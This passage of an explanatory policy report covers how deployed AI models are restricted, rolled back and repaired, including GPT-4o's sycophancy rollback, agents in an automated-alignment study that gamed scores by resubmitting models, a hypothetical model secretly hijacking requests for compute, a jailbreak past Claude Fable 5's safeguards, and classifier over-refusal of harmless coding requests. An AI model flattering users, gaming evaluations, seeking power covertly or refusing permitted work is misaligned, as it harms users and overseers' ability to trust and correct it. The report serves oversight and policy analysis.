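Distance also limits the Commission's power, because most leading developers are American. The Act lets the Commission demand access through a developer's representative, but a representative in Europe can't give it access to a data centre in the United States. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it and restrict its European sales. Both threats are serious for a company with a large European business, but much less so for one willing to leave the European market.

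US export controls might also prevent a developer from complying. The New Indian Express reports that the EU's test of Mythos took months to arrange after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the same could happen again. If the US forbade a company to share a model with foreigners and the Commission demanded the model's weights, the company would have to break either US or EU law, and fining it would not give the Commission access to the model.

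### What a recall would mean

The terms "withdraw" and "recall" come from the law on physical products. Withdrawing a faulty toaster means taking it off the shelf, and recalling it means getting it back from customers. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to return. The table shows how the measures might work in practice, though the Commission has not yet applied any of them.

| Measure | A model on the developer's servers | A model people have downloaded |
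|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The developer removes a version or feature for EU customers | The developer limits new downloads in the EU |
| Withdrawal | The developer accepts no new EU customers | The developer stops offering the file in the EU |
| Recall | The developer also cuts off existing EU customers | The developer asks users to delete their copies |

A recall of a hosted model could be quick and almost complete, because the developer controls the servers and usually knows where its paying customers are. Some people would get round a block by disguising their location, but most businesses would not. The developer would keep the weights, so it could repair the model and restore the service once the Commission was satisfied.

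A quicker recall would be harder on European companies that had built products on the model. Cornelißen advises them to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate business risk, make it easy to change models in their software, and practise switching to a second supplier.

Recalling a model that people have already downloaded would amount to little more than asking them to delete it, as the case of DeepSeek's R1-0528 suggests. The Commission could fine a developer that kept distributing the file, but this would not remove existing copies.

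A European recall would also leave a hosted model running outside the EU, and an agent on an American server can attack a computer in Paris as easily as one in Chicago. A ban on sales in the EU would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Pandit regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but he warns that a company can claim to have fixed the fault, or retire one model and continue with another. He is more interested in powers that could prevent the next incident, and suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed under the code to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Regulators might also require a developer to keep a model off the internet until it has solved a safety problem. For an accident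 in testing, that would be more useful than a recall, provided that the courts accept the Commission's reading of the Act.

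## How a developer repairs a deployed model: the 2025 GPT-4o rollback

The European Commission can order a developer to correct a model, but only the developer can repair it. In a well-documented repair in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing people ahead of honesty or their own interests. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas.

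OpenAI published two posts explaining the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was short, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The dates below come from the second post.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
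| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched usage and feedback, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second account |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the faulty version was fully live for about three days before the rollback began.

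### How the update got through

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model first learns to imitate good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. With two signals, the total reward for an answer can be written as:

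*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the ratings, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights OpenAI gives them. In an invented example, the first rating measures quality and is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one. The second predicts whether users will click thumbs-up and is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one.

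According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI gives no results from removing the changes one at a time.

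OpenAI's tests before release looked mostly good. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding and general chat, but no test that could hold up a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the user trial had gone well.

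That trial was badly suited to catching this flaw because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same approval that the update had trained the model to seek. A larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when test metrics are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, announce small updates along with their known limitations, and release some updates first to volunteers for feedback. Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as the people in the trial did, so their feedback will help only if OpenAI asks them different questions. The company made these promises within days of the rollback, so its posts are not evidence that it kept them.

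Government testing before release would probably have missed the flaw too. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and the American and European testing schemes are designed to test models rather than each change in a model's personality.

### What each repair changes

A language model draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution, *P*_θ(*y* | *s*, *x*), where θ is the weights, *s* is the system prompt and *x* is the conversation so far. Editing the system prompt changes *s*, further training changes θ, and a rollback restores an earlier θ. A classifier filters requests and answers without changing any of these.

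| Repair | Likely time | What may get worse | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Tone and performance on unrelated tasks | The flaw, ordinary requests and long conversations |
| New or stricter classifier | Minutes to change a threshold, longer to train a new classifier | Harmless requests blocked, slower answers | False alarms and disguised attacks |
| Further training | Days or more, including tests | Potentially anything the model does | The whole model |
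| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Recent improvements lost, old flaws restored | The old version with the current prompt, tools and filters |

OpenAI said its new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but the model's weights still made it prone to flattery. A system prompt also applies to every conversation, including those that had no problem. A model told not to flatter may start contradicting users who are right, so the developer has to test for that too.

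A classifier would have been a poor remedy for GPT-4o's flattery. Classifiers work best when the harm is visible in a single exchange, as with instructions for a weapon, but "your plan is excellent" is flattery only if the plan is bad. For misuse, a developer can add a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 seek dangerous help. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest will stop 950 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A developer can loosen the threshold to block fewer harmless requests, but more dangerous ones will get through.

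Further training can change the tendency itself, but it can also cause new faults, as the GPT-4o update did. OpenAI's changes had looked fine separately, so a developer has to test the final model with all the changes combined. An urgent repair needs the same review as any other update, and the review may take longer than the training.

### Why a rollback isn't just a switch

A rollback needs an earlier version that lacks the flaw. OpenAI had one that had served the same users a few days before, so it already knew how that version behaved at scale. Rolling back would not have fixed a jailbreak that worked on every version. In a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power. The company shuts it down and does not restore an earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

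The developer also needs enough servers. Each server has to load the old weights, and someone has to check that it works. In a hypothetical case, a company runs a model on 1,000 servers and can spare 50 at a time. If each batch takes an hour, the rollback takes 20 hours. With no spare servers, users would face delays or errors during the change. If the old version needs 20 per cent more computing power per answer, the company would need 1,200 servers to handle the same traffic afterwards. OpenAI said its own rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

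According to Willison, ChatGPT used its own custom version of GPT-4o, so a rollback there need not have changed what business customers received through the API. Developers commonly let these customers stay on a fixed, dated version so that their products don't change without warning. This protects them from a bad update, but if the fixed version is faulty, they keep the fault until they switch or the developer withdraws that version. A new ChatGPT prompt doesn't help them either, because they write their own. Switching may also break a product whose instructions they had tuned to the old version.

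Some partners may also run copies of the model on their own servers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of every such partner and require them by contract to carry out corrections. They also want contracts that guarantee minimum uptime to include exceptions, because the guarantee could otherwise push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early. A cloud company that rents out the servers can help trace who is running a harmful model.

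### How far retraining can remove a flaw

A rollback does not show whether the developer can train the flaw out of the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known failures, using AI agents in place of human researchers.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
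| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
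| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

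The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. For each failure, the researchers took the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks and combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent.

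The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained model in nearly all simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure.

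Sycophancy, the flaw in GPT-4o, was hard to remove. The best method closed 26.4 per cent of the gap on a model of 2 billion parameters. It steered the model's activations away from flattery to produce better answers, then trained the model towards those answers. Methods that only imitated good answers closed 6 per cent at most. These figures can't be applied directly to GPT-4o, a different model whose flaw OpenAI had only just introduced, but they suggest that showing a model some honest answers may not be enough.

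### A repair can pass its test and still fail

When Chen and colleagues let the agents work towards a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same model closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and fell 11.9 per cent further behind on the other. It had learned to pass one test and was no safer in general. A regulator that named a single benchmark in a repair order could get the same result, even if nobody cheated.

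The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Any authority that allows a company unlimited retests faces this problem, because a borderline model will eventually pass by chance.

Anthropic says in its summary that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but in the paper, scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. After one repair, the score for school mathematics also fell by 10 points. The researchers still accepted these methods because the tests were so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. They wrote that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". If the repairs had no real effect on following instructions,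 all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. That figure assumes independent results, which these may not be because several repairs started from the same model, but some real loss seems likely.

The easiest way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to repair ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. They rejected 73 methods, 69 of them for this reason. The best rejected method scored 48 on their combined scale, and the best accepted one scored 22. A developer in a hurry could be tempted to use the higher-scoring method, which would refuse more of its customers' harmless requests.

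The agents also worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This suggests that a developer could find a promising repair for a large model in days. But the score probably overstates how well the repair works, because the agent had guided its work with the same kind of automated audit that produced the score. The 60 hours also don't include a full review before release.

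In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe another system they built for the same purpose, which also reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Both studies addressed failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where people can't easily check the work, automated research may contain unnoticed errors and create false confidence in a repair. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" describes the evidence better than "reliably". The researchers also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model is likely to undergo.

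### Knowledge that comes back

Some flaws consist of what a model knows, such as hazardous biology, and a developer can try to remove them by unlearning. The usual aim is to minimise:

*L*_forget + λ*L*_retain

The first term is low when the model no longer reproduces the unwanted material, and the second is low when it still performs well on everything else. The developer chooses λ. If λ is too small, the model loses useful skills, and if λ is too large, it keeps the unwanted knowledge.

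*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 unlearning methods of three types. Some push the model's predictions away from its original ones, some scramble its internal processing of the material to be unlearned, and others train it to decline or say that it doesn't know. The researchers found that multiple-choice tests, the usual measure, often overstate success. A model may choose the wrong option and still explain the subject when asked an open question.

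Further training can restore the removed knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that the methods that best withstood retraining on some of the removed material were generally not the ones that best withstood training on an unrelated task. Unrelated training is a particular worry for a commercial model, because a developer's next update or a customer's fine-tuning might accidentally undo the repair.

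Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that knowledge that seemed lost when tested with single questions often reappeared over several turns of conversation, without any further training. Stronger unlearning appeared to hold up better, but often because the model had become rigid rather than because it had lost the knowledge.

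Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that the total change to a model's weights is a misleading guide to whether unlearning will last. In their account, a lasting repair changes the weights that matter most to the unwanted knowledge and spares those the model needs for other things. A method based on this idea made the knowledge harder to revive. For now, before claiming to have removed dangerous knowledge, a developer should still test the model with open questions, long conversations and some retraining, and should repeat those tests after each update.

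### The 2023 plan for corrections

O'Brien and colleagues had proposed much of this planning in September 2023, when they suggested that developers prepare for such failures as security teams prepare for break-ins. They described five kinds of correction. A developer could limit who uses a model, how often they use it, which features they can use or what they use it for, or it could shut the model down. The developer would prepare, monitor the model, act, and then repair the model and review what went wrong.

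Most of the work is done in advance, when the developer decides what evidence will trigger which response, who may order it, and what customers in hospitals or power companies will use in the meantime. For example, if the company found evidence that somebody had used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, it might keep the model only for those essential customers and move everyone else to an older one. Some responses would be automatic. In the hypothetical case of the model that hijacks requests, a rise in bad answers at night automatically shuts off most access, and the staff on duty then shut down the whole model without waking the chief executive.

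The researchers separate containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. OpenAI's prompt change was containment. Its rollback came closer to remediation, although the faulty training recipe still needed work. OpenAI's second post resembles the review the plan recommends, but OpenAI describes reaching a judgement after two days of monitoring and mentions no trigger set in advance.

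Developers were already using some of these measures in 2023, when OpenAI blocked users in Italy and withdrew a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Since then, developers have taken other steps that the plan recommends. Anthropic placed classifiers around Claude Opus 4 and first released Mythos to selected partners, and OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an earlier model. These steps don't prove that the companies were following the plan, and outsiders can less easily see the parts that depend on contracts, backup systems and authority to act at night. The plan also recommends reporting serious incidents to officials, which is now a legal duty in the EU.

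### What a government could order

A government with the right legal power could order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, or order a cloud company to stop running a copy of it. Officials could do this without knowing why the model misbehaves.

To order a rollback, officials would need to know which earlier versions the developer has kept, whether any of them lacks the flaw, how many servers the change requires and which customers are on fixed versions. The developer has most of this information. Before anything goes wrong, a government could reasonably require it to keep at least one tested earlier version ready to run and a list of everyone who hosts a copy. This would take storage, some spare servers and regular testing, but much of the delay in an emergency comes from working out these details.

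Only the developer can choose the reward signals, assemble the training examples and retrain the model its customers use. It makes more sense for a government order to specify the result than the training method. Banning rewards based on thumbs-up clicks, for example, would remove a signal that is often useful, and OpenAI attributed the harm to a combination of several changes. For a sycophantic model, an order might set a maximum rate of flattering answers across several tests, some of them unknown to the developer, and allow a fixed number of attempts. It should also limit refusals of harmless requests, as China's standard does, and require the developer to repeat the tests after the next update.

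## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government had no licensing system for AI models, and the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June had only set up voluntary testing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology companies may send abroad, to order Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models the company had just released. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis, this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

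### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cyber security work.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the US government and received its approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). UK AISI had also tested the safeguards. It found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a US security think tank. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak.

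On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

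Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The shutdown took less than five hours, compared with about a day for OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

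### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (order quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to an Indian student in Boston.

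Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can sign up for a cloud service with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with a virtual private network. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed to those penalties. A hypothetical check that wrongly admitted one in 1,000 of 10 million foreign users would have caused the company to break the order 10,000 times.

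The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Even a perfect check of users' nationality would have left a gap, because nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the models' answers to a foreigner.

### The models return in stages

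Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) lists all the questions.

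On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on release standards. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

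The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense for an export control, which regulates who receives something. Officials could check a list of power companies and agencies, but not the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and later through the cloud companies that resell it. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for others. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

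### A new filter on the same model

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report and left Fable 5's weights unchanged. When the classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.

Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts it tested. A 1 per cent failure rate would matter to someone willing to keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of getting past the classifier at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to spot and study attacks.

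The repair is also narrow. Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and a filter tuned to one technique does not block undiscovered ones, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code, so an attacker might still get much the same help unless its own safeguards intervene. If Anthropic is right that the danger was small, this hardly matters, but then the new filter didn't add much safety either.

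Anthropic says researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic's account, which does not give the number of attempts or the rate of false alarms. The praise for the old safeguards is odd, since the government had acted because Amazon got past them. CAISI may have judged them strong overall despite this weakness, or Anthropic may have summarised a more qualified verdict.

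### Why a good filter raises so many false alarms

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't published how much more often. Such errors are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

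| Hypothetical requests | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of about 10,100 flags are right, or roughly 1 per cent, even though the classifier judges 99 per cent of all requests correctly. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those it catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then:

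share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on *f* than on *c*. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change that share, but cutting *f* to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 9 per cent. Tightening the filter has the opposite effect because it also raises *f*. If a stricter setting raised *c* from 99 to 99.5 per cent and *f* from 1 to 2 per cent, it would stop an average of 0.5 more harmful requests and about 10,000 more harmless ones per million requests.

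False alarms also cluster among the requests that most resemble an attack. If 100,000 of the million requests were about code and all the flags were on those requests, about one coding request in ten would set off the filter. Programmers would immediately notice the false alarms, which people who use the model to write letters would never see.

Anthropic deliberately accepted this trade-off. It sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, and benign tasks such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin", so that a disguised attack has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and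 users were complaining before the suspension.

After 1 July, users complained of more restrictions on coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions. The new classifier probably didn't cause the biology refusals, because Anthropic describes it as a fix for a cyber problem. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of being refused outright, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged can still get an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to separate misuse from legitimate work.

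### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In later tests, the company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic argued that a standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

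The government's written reasons are brief. In the 12 June letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, but he gave no evidence and did not describe the jailbreak. Officials and their allies said more outside the letters. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner had shown a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's cyber capabilities. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said his account came from conversations inside and outside government. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness".

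Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision.

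Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 had signed an open letter against the order by 16 June. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report, unlike most of the signatories. Anthropic chose to show it to her, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the department that issued the order. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at protecting systems. The extra false alarms in coding partly support her warning.

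An export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the administration's case persuasive, arguing that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious step was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. CNAS calls the jailbreak's severity contested and doesn't take a side, but it blames the lack of a standing process for assessing such reports.

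Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon's report showed, though most of it comes from the company's own tests, and the government has published none. But the report showed one use of the bypass, and an attacker may be able to do more with it. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell below the level of Mythos. On that view, the fact that weaker models could do the tasks in the report matters less than whether the same bypass could unlock harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such capability, but neither side has released tests that would let outsiders check.

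Anthropic's prediction about new releases has proved less accurate. The government did not shut down the other models that could do the same things. It did slow one launch by asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The wider release followed in July.

Politics makes the motive for the order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it.

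### An export law built for other things

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions that Commerce cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military intelligence in certain countries. BIS does this in an "is informed" letter, which can take effect immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had never before used its power to place interim controls, according to an export control expert consulted by Reuters.

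The order's legal weak point is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Customers send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but they never receive the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model's technology.

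Commerce could argue that access might eventually transfer part of the technology, because a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. But BIS has said that potential access isn't a release. Rozenshtein also suggests that some replies could themselves count as controlled technology, if they contain information needed for hacking tools that the law already covers. Lutnick's order, however, applied to the models as a whole and named no such tools. The law fits the models' weights best, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control limited to them would have affected only the company's foreign staff.

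Another problem is that the regulation is about military intelligence in particular countries, yet the order covered every foreigner in the world, including hospital staff in Canada. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills give the risk finding some factual basis, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's procedure for consulting other agencies and the public. Kessler confirmed there had been no interagency review and said this kind of letter did not need one.

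Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, which came out after Bloomberg published the letter, is more sceptical. The essay's reading seems stronger, at least for ordinary customers who only query a model.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Commerce therefore remains free to issue a similar order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary path, which makes that path look less voluntary.

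An export control is a fast way to correct a model, and it gives officials a lot of leverage because they can keep the restriction until they are satisfied with the repair. Commerce did not have to know how to fix Fable 5 or prove that anyone had misused it. But an export control restricts who may receive a model instead of targeting its flaw, so Anthropic had to shut out its American customers as well, including people who were using the models to defend networks.

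It also has no effect on foreign models such as Kimi K2.7. While Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 took some top positions in public rankings. Lawfare reports a lasting loss of trust among users abroad, and a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. If such customers move to models with downloadable weights, no government will be able to switch off their models in an emergency.

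### Grading a jailbreak

In his three June letters, as reported, Lutnick did not specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
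| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist work, or the finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

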